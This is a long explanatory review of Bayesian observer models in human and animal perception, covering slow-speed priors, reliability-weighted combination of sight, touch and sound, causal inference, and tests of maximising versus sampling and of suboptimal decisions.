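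Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, inferred the prior from choice curves. Five people watched pairs of drifting gratings, which varied in speed and contrast, for one second and chose the faster one. Each person contributed 72 choice curves of 80 trials each. In their model, the slope of the log prior affects only the position of a curve, while the noise affects both its position and its steepness. They could therefore estimate the noise from the steepness and then the prior from the remaining shift, much as in the calculation with stimuli at 3 and 2.75.

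For all five people, the best-fitting prior was highest at the slowest speed tested and fell steadily as speed increased. It had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Over the middle of the range it roughly followed a power law. The slope of the log prior becomes shallower with speed under a power law, whereas it becomes steeper under a Gaussian. The noise grew approximately in proportion to speed and fell with contrast. With 18 parameters per person, the model described the choices nearly as well as separate curves fitted to all 72 conditions, which needed 144 parameters. Two earlier models with Gaussian priors did much worse, and for one participant they were not much better than guessing at random. Part of the gap arose because the procedure concentrated trials near the point of subjective equality, where answers are close to random under any model.

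A good fit is weaker evidence for a Bayesian model when the prior can take any shape. Manning and colleagues warn that such a model can explain practically any bias if nothing constrains the prior. For example, some researchers had reported that very fast gratings look faster at low contrast, the opposite of the usual effect. Stocker and Simoncelli saw this in none of their five participants, but note that their model could have fitted it with a prior that rises at high speeds. They propose a stricter test, in which the prior and noise estimated from one task would have to predict the same person's behaviour in another. Even this could be hard to interpret, because the prior and the noise may both depend on where in the visual field the stimulus appears.

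There are independent reasons to expect a slow-speed prior. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* points out that most objects in the world are stationary. *Hierarchical motion perception as causal inference* adds that, because of friction, objects that touch usually do not move relative to each other. When its model was free to fit people's reports of complex motion, most of the prior probability for every observer lay at exactly zero velocity. This prior differs in shape from the bell curve and the power law, although all three favour slow motion.

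Newer attempts to extend the prior have had mixed results. *No error on the side of safety* interprets judgments of approaching and receding sounds as consistent with a speed prior and calls the results an initial validation. *Failure to replicate the Aubert-Fleischl effect* retested a classic report that a moving object looks slower when the eyes follow it than when they stay still. One Bayesian explanation was that following an object makes the measurement of its speed less precise, which gives the slow prior more influence. The experiment, with 50 participants, found no large difference in perceived speed. This counts against that explanation, but the contrast illusions do not depend on it.

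People sometimes see tilts as further from the most frequent orientations than they are, which a Gaussian prior with constant noise cannot explain because it can only pull estimates towards the prior's peak. According to *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025), Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker proposed an explanation in 2015 that keeps the Bayesian observer but changes the noise. They assumed that the sensory system devotes more of its capacity to frequent stimuli and so measures them more precisely. The likelihood then has a longer tail on the side of the rarer stimuli, which can push the posterior mean away from the prior's peak. In their model, noise inside the observer pushes estimates away from the common values, while noise in the stimulus pulls them closer.

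## Combining two sources of evidence

In the tilt experiment, the participant has one measurement, but people often have several. Someone who picks up a cup both sees and feels how wide it is, and the two impressions rarely agree exactly. Since 2002, experiments with two sources of evidence have provided a demanding test of the Bayesian observer. The experimenter measures the noise of each source alone, then uses the model to predict how the participant will respond when both are present, with no parameters left to adjust.

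### Weighting by reliability

Suppose that the line in the tilt experiment is slightly raised, so that the participant can also run a finger along it. The eye supplies a measurement x₁ with noise σ₁, the finger supplies x₂ with noise σ₂, and the two errors are independent. The likelihoods of independent measurements multiply, so their logarithms add. Apart from a constant, the log likelihood of a tilt s is

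-(x₁ - s)²/(2σ₁²) - (x₂ - s)²/(2σ₂²)

At the peak the derivative is zero, so (x₁ - s)/σ₁² + (x₂ - s)/σ₂² = 0. Solving for s gives

ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = (1/σ₁²)/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 - w₁

Each source's weight is thus its share of the total reliability, 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². The variance of the estimate is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² = 1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) = σ₁²σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

which means that the reliabilities add. No other weighted average is less noisy. With a weight w on the first source and 1 - w on the second, the variance is smallest where wσ₁² = (1 - w)σ₂², and this gives the same weights again.

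If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the eye and 2 for the finger, the reliabilities (inverse variances) are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89. When the eye's measurement is +1 and the finger's is -1, the best estimate is 0.6.

The same relative weights apply when the participant only has to name the cue. Each source adds a term 2μx/σ² to the log odds, so in this example L = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + log[π/(1 - π)], and the eye's measurement again has four times the weight of the finger's. With equal priors, accuracy rises from 84% with the eye alone to 87% with both.

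That is a modest improvement, and it can never be very large. If source 1 is the better one, the combined noise is σ₁/√(1 + σ₁²/σ₂²). This is lowest when the two sources are equally good, at 0.71σ₁, which is 29% less than the noise of source 1 alone.

| Noise of the worse source (better source = 1) | Weight on the better source | Combined noise | Gain over the better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 29% |
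| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 2% |

The table assumes independent errors. If the errors of two equally good sources have correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + r)/2, so a correlation of 0.5 cuts the gain from 29% to 13%.

A Gaussian prior with mean ν and standard deviation γ adds the term -(s - ν)²/(2γ²) to the log likelihood. This has the same form as the other two terms, so the prior enters the formula as one more source:

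ŝ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂² + ν/γ²)/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/γ²)

With ν = 0 and γ = 2, the weights are 0.67 for the eye, 0.17 for the finger and 0.17 for the prior. With only one measurement, the formula reduces to the shrinkage of the previous section. Unlike a measurement, the prior mean is the same on every trial, so it pulls the estimates towards one value without adding scatter. This matters when experimenters try to infer sensory noise from the scatter of people's answers. Engineers apply the same formula repeatedly to sensor readings in the Kalman filter. Researchers have begun to ask whether language models weight text and images in this way.

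### Sight, touch and sound

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, tested the rule on four people who judged the height of a virtual raised bar. The participants saw the bar in a mirror as a three-dimensional pattern of dots. They grasped it with a thumb and index finger that they could not see, and felt it through two force-feedback devices. Ernst and Banks could therefore give the bar one height for the eye and another for the hand. They also made vision less reliable by scattering the dots in depth at four levels, from no scatter to twice the depth of the bar.

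Participants first judged height using one sense at a time. In each trial they saw or felt two bars for one second each, one of them always 55 mm high, and said which was taller. The threshold was the difference in height between the point of subjective equality and the point at which people called the comparison bar taller 84% of the time. It was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch, and for vision it rose from 4% with unscattered dots to 20% with the most scattered ones. Each sense's weight should be inversely proportional to its squared threshold, so vision should have a weight of 0.085²/(0.04² + 0.085²), or 0.82, with unscattered dots and 0.15 with the most scattered ones.

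Participants then saw and felt the bars at the same time. In one bar of each pair, the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm around an average of 55 mm, while in the other they agreed. According to the predicted weights, a bar that looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high should match an ordinary bar of 56.9 mm when the dots are clean and one of 52.9 mm when they are most scattered. The weights can therefore be calculated from the shift of the choice curve. The weight on vision fell as scatter increased, much as predicted, even though the amount of scatter changed at random from trial to trial and participants had only a second to adjust. None of them reported noticing the conflicts between seen and felt heights.

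The shift alone does not prove that people merge the two senses, because they might rely on sight in some trials and touch in the others. In the tilt example, an observer who uses the eye on 80% of trials and the finger on 20% has the same average estimate as one who merges them, but the variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. The noise is therefore 1.26 instead of 0.89, which is higher than with the eye alone, so the slope of the curve distinguishes the two strategies. Ernst and Banks found that thresholds with both senses were close to the formula's predictions, which run from about 3.6% with clean dots to 7.8% with the most scattered.

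The result also changed how psychologists understood "visual capture". In an older experiment, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular, and the shape they perceived depended almost entirely on what they saw. Reliability weighting explains this without a special rule in favour of vision, since a much more precise source receives nearly all the weight. When Ernst and Banks made the visual information unreliable enough, touch dominated instead.

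Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, found the same reversal with sight and sound. People compared the positions of two events, each a blurred patch of light with a click. They could locate the click to within about 6 degrees and the patches to within 1 to 20 degrees, depending on the blur. Small patches drew the sound towards them, as a ventriloquist's puppet does, whereas very blurred patches seemed to lie where the click was. Hearing had the greater influence only when the blur was extreme. The sound carried just one of the signals that normally reveal its direction, the difference in arrival time between the ears. With the most closely matched patch and click, the average noise across six observers was lower than with a single sense by a factor of 1.425, close to the predicted 1.414. Yet only one of the six was significantly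 more precise with both senses than with the better one alone.

When people use two sources of evidence to name a category, the weight they give each source should depend on how well it separates the categories, as well as on sensory noise. Smell separates coffee from black tea better than colour does, but colour is better for telling coffee from a latte. In the log odds, each source's weight is proportional to the distance between the two category averages on that dimension, divided by the sum of the sensory variance and the variance within the categories. In *Sensory cue-combination in the context of newly learned categories*, Bankieris, Bejjanki and Aslin (2017) taught people two invented categories that differed in the pitch of a tone and the number of dots on a screen. The categories were further apart in pitch than in number of dots, and varied less in pitch. Participants gave the tone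 about 0.08 more weight than sensory noise alone would justify, and their weights did not differ detectably from those of an observer who also used the layout of the categories.

### When the sources may have different causes

Two measurements should only be averaged if they concern the same thing. Someone who hears a dog bark on the left and sees a cat on the right should not average the two locations. Ernst and Banks kept the difference between the seen and felt heights below 11% of the bar's height, and suspected that people would discount one sense if the difference were larger.

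Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, made the decision to merge part of the Bayesian calculation. Their observer considers two hypotheses about a flash measured at x_V and a sound measured at x_A. If they have one cause, both come from a single position, drawn from a bell curve centred straight ahead with standard deviation σ_P. If they have two causes, each has its own position, drawn independently from that curve. Bayes' rule then works as it did for cues A and B:

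log odds of one cause = log[p(x_V, x_A | one cause)/p(x_V, x_A | two causes)] + log[p_common/(1 - p_common)]

Here p_common is the prior probability of a common cause. Neither hypothesis specifies where the flash and the sound are, so each likelihood is an average over all the positions that the hypothesis allows. For one cause the result is

p(x_V, x_A | one cause) = exp{-[(x_V - x_A)²σ_P² + x_V²σ_A² + x_A²σ_V²]/(2D)}/(2π√D)

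with D = σ_V²σ_A² + σ_V²σ_P² + σ_A²σ_P². For two causes it is the product of two separate bell curves, with variances σ_V² + σ_P² and σ_A² + σ_P². Only the one-cause formula contains the distance between the measurements, so a large distance counts against a common cause.

The observer seldom becomes certain either way. To keep the expected squared error as low as possible, it calculates where the sound would be under each hypothesis and averages the two answers:

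ŝ_A = P(one cause) × merged estimate + P(two causes) × estimate from the sound alone

The merged estimate uses both measurements and the prior, as in the three-source formula above.

In the experiment, 19 people saw a brief flash and heard a burst of noise, each at one of five positions from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. On every trial they reported both positions by pressing keys. The best-fitting values averaged 2.1 degrees for visual noise, 9.2 for auditory noise and 12.3 for σ_P, and the prior probability of a common cause averaged 0.28. Putting these averages into the formulas gives the following results for a sound measured straight ahead.

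| Flash measured at | Probability of one cause | Estimated position of the sound | Estimate if one cause were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 39% | 0° | 0° |
| 5° | 36% | 1.6° | 4.6° |
| 10° | 27% | 2.5° | 9.2° |
| 20° | 7% | 1.3° | 18.4° |

As the flash moves away from the sound, it at first shifts the sound's perceived position further, and then its influence fades. No fixed set of weights can produce this pattern. With four parameters, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in the pooled answers, while a model that always merges the two signals accounted for 56%. Körding and colleagues also fitted the model to half of the data, and it predicted the other half almost as well, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. A version that chose the most probable position instead of the average fitted somewhat worse.

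The model also explains an odd finding from an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to a sound and said whether it came from the same place as a flash. When they judged the places to be different, they pointed to the side of the sound away from the flash, as if the flash had repelled it. In the model, this apparent repulsion comes from sorting the trials by the participant's own judgment. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the flash is 5 degrees to the right. When noise shifts the measured sound to the right, the measurement is close to the flash and people tend to infer one cause. They therefore infer two causes mostly on trials when noise shifts the measured sound to the left.

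### How much the standard tests can show

The predicted gains are so small that precision is a poor guide to the rule people use. In *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, Jones (2016) compares fourteen possible rules and shows that quite different ones often predict nearly the same sensitivity. In the tilt example, d' is 2 for the eye alone and 1 for the finger alone. Optimal weighting raises it to √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. An observer who divides each measurement by its noise and adds the results has a d' of 3/√2, or 2.12. The corresponding accuracies are 84% for the eye alone, 86% for simple addition and 87% for optimal weighting. With 500 trials in each condition, chance typically produces a difference of about two percentage points between conditions.

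A common analysis makes the problem worse. To show that people merge two senses, researchers test whether they are more precise with both than with the better one alone. Many studies determine the better sense from the group average, but it can differ from person to person. Suppose that half the participants have noise of 1 for sight and 2 for touch, and the other half the reverse. The group average is 1.5 for each sense. If everyone uses only their own better sense when both are available, the average noise is 1. Although nobody has merged anything, this looks like a gain of 33%, which is more than optimal merging could achieve.

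Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, measured this problem by simulating thousands of experiments with 30 observers each. When no simulated observer merged the sources, the group comparison still found a significant benefit in up to 100% of experiments. Comparing each observer with their own better source kept false positives within the usual 5%. Of 45 studies published between 2002 and 2022, 80% had used the faulty comparison, including some of Scheller and Nardini's own. Their findings aren't necessarily wrong, because the error disappears if everyone is better with the same sense and shrinks when each person's two senses are about equally precise.

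Scheller and Nardini count Ernst and Banks among the studies that used the group comparison. But Ernst and Banks's conclusion has other support, because people who relied only on their better sense would not have shifted their weights gradually as the dots became more scattered. Some other studies checked only whether precision differed from the optimal prediction, which is also not enough. If one source is three times as noisy as the other, the predictions for optimal merging and for ignoring the worse source differ by only 5%, so data that fit one will usually fit the other.

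A better design adjusts the stimuli until each person is equally precise with both sources, so that the predicted gain is close to its maximum of 29%. It then uses the person's own better source as the comparison and measures the weights as well as the noise. In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) used this design in a preregistered replication of Alais and Burr. They tested 36 people without long training and adjusted the size of the light patch until each person located it about as precisely as the sound. Each person then completed 4,680 trials over two days.

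The noise with both senses matched the prediction on average, and 24 of the 36 people were more precise with both senses than with either one alone. But people gave vision more weight than its reliability justified, and the excess was significant in 20 individuals. These results are compatible because moderate errors in the weights reduce precision very little. With two equally good sources, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.5 raise the noise by only 2%. The measured weights are therefore a more sensitive test of the simple rule than the noise is, and the rule fails that test by a small margin.

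Meijer and colleagues think the most likely reason participants gave vision too much weight is that they were unsure whether the light and the sound had a common cause. Thirteen people said that the two had sometimes seemed to come from different places, and seven of them added, without being asked, that they had then reported the light's location. The remaining 23 also gave vision too much weight, but an observer can allow for separate causes without being aware of a conflict. Other explanations are that people trust vision because it is usually the better sense for location, or that a sound makes a simultaneous light easier to see. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers also need a conflict between the light and the sound to measure the weights, but that conflict gives participants a reason not to merge the two. Meijer and colleagues suggest using more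 trials without conflict and more natural pairings, such as a face with its voice.

Another distortion arises when people answer on a continuous scale, for instance by pointing, instead of choosing between two options. Their answers tend to drift towards the middle of the range, as they would under a prior centred there. Aston, Negen and colleagues (2021), in *Central tendency biases must be accounted for to consistently capture Bayesian cue combination*, show that this can hide a real gain in precision, because the drift is usually stronger when the evidence is poorer. Take two sources that each have noise of 2, with a prior whose standard deviation is also 2. Merging them optimally lowers the sensory noise to 1.41, a gain of 29%. But the prior multiplies the answers' distances from the middle by 0.5 with one source and by 0.67 with both, so the scatter of the answers falls only from 1.00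 to 0.94, an apparent gain of 6%. The drift also lowers measured weights. If the true weight on vision is 0.8 and the answers shrink by a quarter, a simple regression gives 0.6.

Researchers can correct for this by fitting a straight line to the answers as a function of the true positions, then dividing the variance around the line by the square of its slope. In the example, this restores the noise values of 2 and 1.41. To recover the weights, they include the pull towards the middle as a separate parameter in the model. When Aston and colleagues reanalysed data from 68 children who had located sights and sounds, the benefit of having both senses was 0.27 standard deviations without the correction and 0.41 with it. Using raw errors, which mix this pull with the noise, gave 0.72. Ernst and Banks largely avoided the problem by having people compare two bars, each of which they both saw and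 felt. People's estimates of the two bars were about equally noisy, and a Gaussian prior does not affect such comparisons.

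## Tests of the Bayesian observer in people and animals

Ernst and Banks inferred the noise of each sense from the steepness of choice curves, as most researchers do. This works if people always give the answer that their posterior favours. Someone who instead chooses each answer with its posterior probability has a shallower curve even if their senses are equally good, and an experimenter would mistake the extra randomness for sensory noise. Since 2012, researchers have tested which of the two strategies people use. They have also varied the noise from trial to trial to see whether the criterion moves as Bayes' rule requires, and worked out when they can infer the prior from people's choices.

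### Maximising or sampling

In the running example with equal priors, a measurement of 1 gives a posterior of 88% for cue A. When this measurement occurs, a maximiser is right 88% of the time, but a sampler, which answers "B" on 12% of those occasions, is right with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. Averaged over all measurements, the maximiser scores 84% and the sampler about 77.5%. (Language models have a temperature setting that makes their choices more or less random, which a later section covers.)

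A single score cannot distinguish a maximiser from a sampler, because a maximiser whose noise had a standard deviation of 1.32 instead of 1 would also score 77.5%. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, therefore showed people some trials twice. Participants saw a faint dark disk and a faint bright disk one after the other, each in random visual noise, and reported the order. Each block repeated 50 trials with exactly the same noise. A maximiser with no internal noise would give the same answer both times on every repeated trial. A sampler with a posterior of 60% for one order would give the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. With a posterior of 50%, that probability would be 50%.

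People do have internal noise, which differs between the two showings. Researchers can use the percentages of correct and repeated answers to estimate the ratio of internal noise to image noise. For a maximiser, this ratio should be the same whether the disks are faint or clear. A sampler's random choices would look like extra internal noise, especially when the disks are faint. Even for a sampler with no other internal noise, the apparent ratio would rise from 0.93 at 75% correct to 1.89 at 58% correct. The ratio did not rise in this way for three practised observers, who each completed almost 10,000 trials. When they scored below 70%, their ratios were lower than any sampler of this kind could produce.

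Sampling also loses too much information to explain the best human performance. Murray and colleagues define efficiency as the squared ratio of an observer's d' to that of an ideal observer. In the running example, the sampler's 77.5% corresponds to a d' of 1.51, compared with the ideal observer's 2, so its efficiency is 57%. The loss is greater in harder tasks. At 69% correct, a sampler's efficiency is at most 44%, but people in an earlier experiment on detecting differences in contrast had efficiencies of up to 83%, with a standard error of 15 points. In another experiment, people detecting symmetry had an efficiency of 50% at a performance level where a sampler's is at most 26%.

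The evidence against sampling is weaker for beginners. Murray and colleagues also tested 22 inexperienced students for one session each and analysed the data of 21. For 17 of them, the noise ratio rose less at low accuracy than it would for a sampler without internal noise. But the results were compatible with a sampler whose internal noise was as large as the noise in the image. Practice may reduce sampling. In an older experiment on a simpler form of matching, in which people copy the overall frequencies of the outcomes, fewer than half the participants still matched after 1,800 trials. When people sorted clearly audible sounds into two overlapping categories, model fits favoured sampling. Murray and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to sample when they perceive the stimulus well but its category is ambiguous.

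Comparing two stimuli offers another test, with no need for repeated trials. Let both stimuli have noise σ, and let the prior be Gaussian with mean ν and standard deviation γ. As before, α = γ²/(γ² + σ²) is the shrinkage factor. After a measurement x, the posterior for a stimulus is a bell curve with mean αx + (1 - α)ν and variance

1/(1/σ² + 1/γ²) = ασ²

The maximiser picks the stimulus with the larger posterior mean. Its choice curve is Φ((s₂ - s₁)/(√2 σ)) whatever the prior, because α cancels.

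The sampler draws one value at random from each posterior and picks the stimulus with the larger draw. The difference between the two posterior means averages α(s₂ - s₁) and has variance 2α²σ², and each draw adds the posterior variance ασ²:

P("2 larger") = Φ( α(s₂ - s₁)/√(2α²σ² + 2ασ²) ) = Φ( (s₂ - s₁)/(√2 σ √(1 + 1/α)) )

The sampler's just noticeable difference is therefore √(1 + 1/α) times the maximiser's. It grows as the prior narrows, because α falls and the posterior means get closer together faster than the posteriors narrow. If the observer averages n draws from each posterior, the factor becomes √(1 + 1/(nα)). The table gives the difference needed for 75% "2 larger" answers when σ = 1.

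| Standard deviation of the prior | α | Maximiser | Sampler, one draw | Sampler, ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

The experimenter does not know σ, so cannot infer the strategy from one just noticeable difference. If the just noticeable difference changed when the prior became narrower, that would be evidence of sampling. Fernandes (2013), in *Uncertainty, generalization, and neural representation of relevant variables for decision making*, describes an experiment of this kind that he carried out with Daniel Acuna, Max Berniker and Konrad Körding. They varied the uncertainty of people's priors and found no measurable effect on their just noticeable differences. Acuna and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the published version in 2015. This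 result favours maximising and supports the usual practice of measuring sensory noise from the steepness of choice curves.

The test is strongest against an observer who takes one draw. When the prior's standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, the just noticeable difference rises by 63% with one draw but by only 15% with ten, and the smaller rise is much easier to miss. Schütt, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Point Estimate Observers*, note that a sampler who takes many draws behaves like the exact Bayesian observer, so theories of sampling make distinctive predictions only if people take few draws.

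### When the noise changes

A symmetric left-or-right task cannot show whether people adjust their criterion to the noise, because the best criterion is the midpoint whatever the noise level. Denison, Adler and colleagues (2018), in *Humans incorporate attention-dependent uncertainty into perceptual decisions and confidence*, avoided this problem by using two categories with the same centre. The tilts of striped patches followed a bell curve around horizontal in both categories, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees in category 1 and 12 degrees in category 2.

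Small measured tilts therefore favour category 1, and large ones in either direction favour category 2. Measurement noise widens both distributions, to variances of σ² + 9 and σ² + 144. Setting the two likelihoods equal gives the best boundary b, on either side of horizontal:

b² = [(σ² + 9)(σ² + 144)/135] × log[(σ² + 144)/(σ² + 9)]

The boundary is at 5.2 degrees without noise, 8.3 degrees when σ is 5, and 12.6 degrees when σ is 10. With more noise, a nearly horizontal patch often looks quite tilted, so the observer should assign larger measured tilts to category 1.

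Denison and colleagues changed the noise through attention alone. A cue first pointed to one of four locations or to all of them. Shortly afterward, a patch appeared at each location for 80 milliseconds, and then a second cue indicated which patch to report. When the first cue pointed to a single location, it matched the second cue 80% of the time. Twelve people completed about 2,000 trials each and were most accurate when the first cue had pointed to the patch they had to report and least accurate when it had pointed to a different one.

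People's boundaries moved in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. Denison and colleagues estimated the boundaries separately for each kind of cue and found that they lay 7.5 degrees further out on average after a misleading cue than after a correct one, although this difference varied widely between people. A Bayesian model predicted answers left out of the fitting much better than a model with fixed boundaries did, by an average of 102 points of log likelihood per person (95% interval 45 to 167). But two simpler rules did slightly better. The advantage over fixed boundaries was 124 points when the boundary was a linear function of the noise and 129 when it was quadratic. People evidently allowed for their noise, but they might have done so without calculating a posterior.

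Adjustment can also be incomplete. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) compared people's boundaries with the optimal ones at seven levels of contrast. The boundaries were further from optimal at low contrast, and autistic and non-autistic participants showed no detectable difference in this pattern.

Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer (2023), in *Bayesian and Discriminative Models for Active Visual Perception across Saccades*, found a more serious failure. Each saccade, or rapid eye movement, shifts the image on the retina, so the brain must work out whether an object has moved or only the eye has. Twenty people looked from a cross to a blurred spot and said whether the spot had jumped while their eyes were moving. The colour of the cross indicated whether the probability of a jump was 90% or 10%. With more blur, a Bayesian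 observer's answers should depend more on the colour, but people's answers depended on it less.

Another 14 people marked where the spot had landed instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Like a Bayesian observer, they relied more on the prior (what they had learned about typical jumps) as the blur increased. Two macaques doing a version of the yes-or-no task relied less on the prior when the image was noisier, but more when the noise came from their own eye movements. So whether noise increased or decreased reliance on the prior depended on the kind of answer and the source of the noise.

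Subramanian and colleagues explain the yes-or-no results with a discriminative model, which learns to map sensory evidence directly to answers. A Bayesian observer instead has a model of how each state of the world produces evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the state from the evidence. The discriminative model doesn't require a separate prior that the observer could rely on when the image gets worse.

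The design allows another explanation of the human result. Participants learned the prior on trials with sharp spots, but on trials with blurred spots the true probability of a jump was 50% whatever the colour. Because participants received feedback, some may have learned that colour was uninformative when the spot was blurred.

People may also misjudge how noisy their evidence is. They use base rates almost optimally in many perceptual tasks, but ignore them when guessing a stranger's occupation from a description. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) proposes that the difference arises because people are blind to some of the noise in their own reasoning, and so give the description too much weight and the base rate too little.

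### Mice with a changing prior

The experiments so far gave people a prior or trained them on one. Mice have had the harder task of tracking a prior that changes without warning. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, taught 139 mice this task, which is described in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025). A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse gets a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for an error.

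For the first 90 trials, the patch is equally likely to appear on either side. After that, it appears on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and the favored side switches with each new block. The contrast varies between trials. At zero contrast the patch is invisible, but the computer still assigns a correct side using the block's odds, so the mouse can do better than chance only by using the prior.

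The choice curves from the two kinds of block differ in the direction that the prior predicts. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), Findling, Hubert and colleagues report that the gap between the curves was widest at zero contrast and almost disappeared at full contrast. They take this as evidence for a prior, because a habit of turning the wheel one way would shift choices equally at every contrast. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (2021) found that performance on the task was indistinguishable across the participating laboratories.

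That argument rules out a habit that operates regardless of what the mouse sees, but a criterion shift from any cause moves the curve most in the middle and hardly at all at the ends. Contrast also changes signal strength more than noise, so the task does not test whether the criterion moves with σ².

The mice made good but imperfect use of the blocks. At zero contrast, they chose the correct side on 58.7% of trials. A mouse that knew the current odds would score 80% by maximising and 68% by sampling. But mice have to infer the odds from earlier trials, so Findling and colleagues compared them with a simulated observer that makes this inference optimally and then samples its answer. The simulated observer scored 61.1%, and would have scored higher by maximising. It also adapted faster after the odds reversed, with a time constant of 2.4 trials, compared with 5.0 for the mice.

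The mice fell short partly because of how they estimated the prior. In most sessions, a running average of the mouse's own recent choices explained its behaviour better than the optimal estimate did. The typical time constant of this average was 5.45 trials, which means that a choice six trials back counts about 40% as much as the latest one. A better estimate would use the sides on which the patch had appeared, which the mouse could always work out from which way it turned and whether it got water. If it averages its choices instead, each error pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. The mice showed this effect at zero contrast, where they did better after correct choices than after errors. Even so, an observer that averages its choices with a time constant close to the mice's scores only 1.9% below the optimal one.

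Choices cannot show where in the brain the prior enters, because a prior that affects early vision and one that affects only the final decision can shift the curve in the same way. Findling and colleagues therefore tried to read the optimal prior from neural activity in the half second before the patch appeared. They succeeded in 30% of 242 brain regions, including the lateral geniculate nucleus and the primary visual cortex, both early stages of vision. After they added imaging data and applied a stricter statistical correction, the result held in 24% of regions.

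Some of this activity might reflect the mouse leaning or looking towards the side where it expects the patch. In 38% of the sessions tested, video of the animal's movements also predicted the prior. But the neural activity still carried information about the prior after Findling and colleagues removed the part that the video could predict. The prior they read from the brain predicted which way the mice would turn at zero contrast. These results support theories in which expectations reach even the early stages of perception, but they do not prove that each region uses the information found in it.

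### Suboptimal choices and rival models

The mice came close to the optimum, but researchers have documented many larger failures. In their 2018 review, *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (who also led the attention experiment) collected examples from across the field. People put their criterion in the wrong place, adjust it too little, misjudge their confidence and give the wrong weights to sources of evidence. Rahnev and Denison argued that asking whether behaviour is optimal has limited value, partly because the answer depends on the researcher's assumptions. They urged researchers to build detailed observer models and test them on many tasks.

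Defenders of the Bayesian observer can reply that people may follow the right strategy imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) lists several findings of suboptimal behavior, including poor visual search when the items are correlated and failures to search where rewards are highest. It points out that none of these studies could distinguish a wrong strategy from imprecise calculation.

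In the running example, overall accuracy is not enough to distinguish random errors in the comparison from a wrong criterion. Suppose one person uses the right criterion, but comparing the measurement with it adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total noise rises to 1.12 and accuracy falls from 84% to 81%. Another person with no such errors but a criterion of 0.5 also scores 81%. The first person does equally well with both cues, while the second identifies 93% of B's and only 69% of A's.

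Errors in the calculation are harder to distinguish from sensory noise, because both make the curve shallower. An earlier change-detection experiment by the same research group found that adding late noise to the model barely improved its fit. But the sensory noise was a free parameter, so its fitted value could have absorbed the effect of errors in the calculation. Measuring the sensory noise independently would prevent this.

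Two-choice tasks may also make people look closer to optimal than they are. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) concluded from four experiments with more than two alternatives that most of the information in the sensory representation is lost before the decision.

Other researchers have looked for a rule that explains people's choices better than the Bayesian observer does. To find the probability of a category, the Bayesian observer adds up the probabilities of every state of the world that belongs to it. This is easy with one tilt, but a scene with many objects that cast light on each other has an enormous number of possible states. Schütt and colleagues therefore proposed a "point estimate observer", which finds the most probable state in each category and compares only those two.

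For cues at +1 and -1, each category contains just one state, so the two observers agree. They disagree in Denison's task. The most probable tilt for a measurement x makes the same exponential term appear as in the Bayesian calculation, but the constant in front of it no longer depends on the noise. The boundary becomes

b² = [(σ² + 9)(σ² + 144)/135] × 2 log(12/3)

Without noise this gives 5.2 degrees, the same as the Bayesian boundary. At σ = 5 it gives 10.9 degrees, compared with 8.3 for the Bayesian boundary, and at σ = 10 it gives 23.4 compared with 12.6. An observer whose boundary moves outwards with the noise is therefore not necessarily Bayesian, so a test also has to measure how far the boundary moves.

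Schütt and colleagues compared the models on human data from five categorisation tasks, and no model was best in all five. The point estimate observer did better than the Bayesian observer in two tasks, about equally well in two others and decisively worse in one. Two observers that approximate the posterior with a few samples also did better than the Bayesian observer, but in a different set of tasks.

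The main argument for point estimates is that finding a maximum usually takes less computation than adding up probabilities. Halving the error of an estimate based on sampling, for example, takes four times as many samples. Schütt and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the same holds for the brain is a leap of faith, since nobody knows which procedures it uses. The brain might have an efficient way to do the full calculation in the situations that matter.

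### What lapses may mean

All these models normally include a lapse rate. Two studies of rodents suggest that many lapses are part of the animal's strategy, although modellers usually attribute them to blinks, slips and wandering attention.

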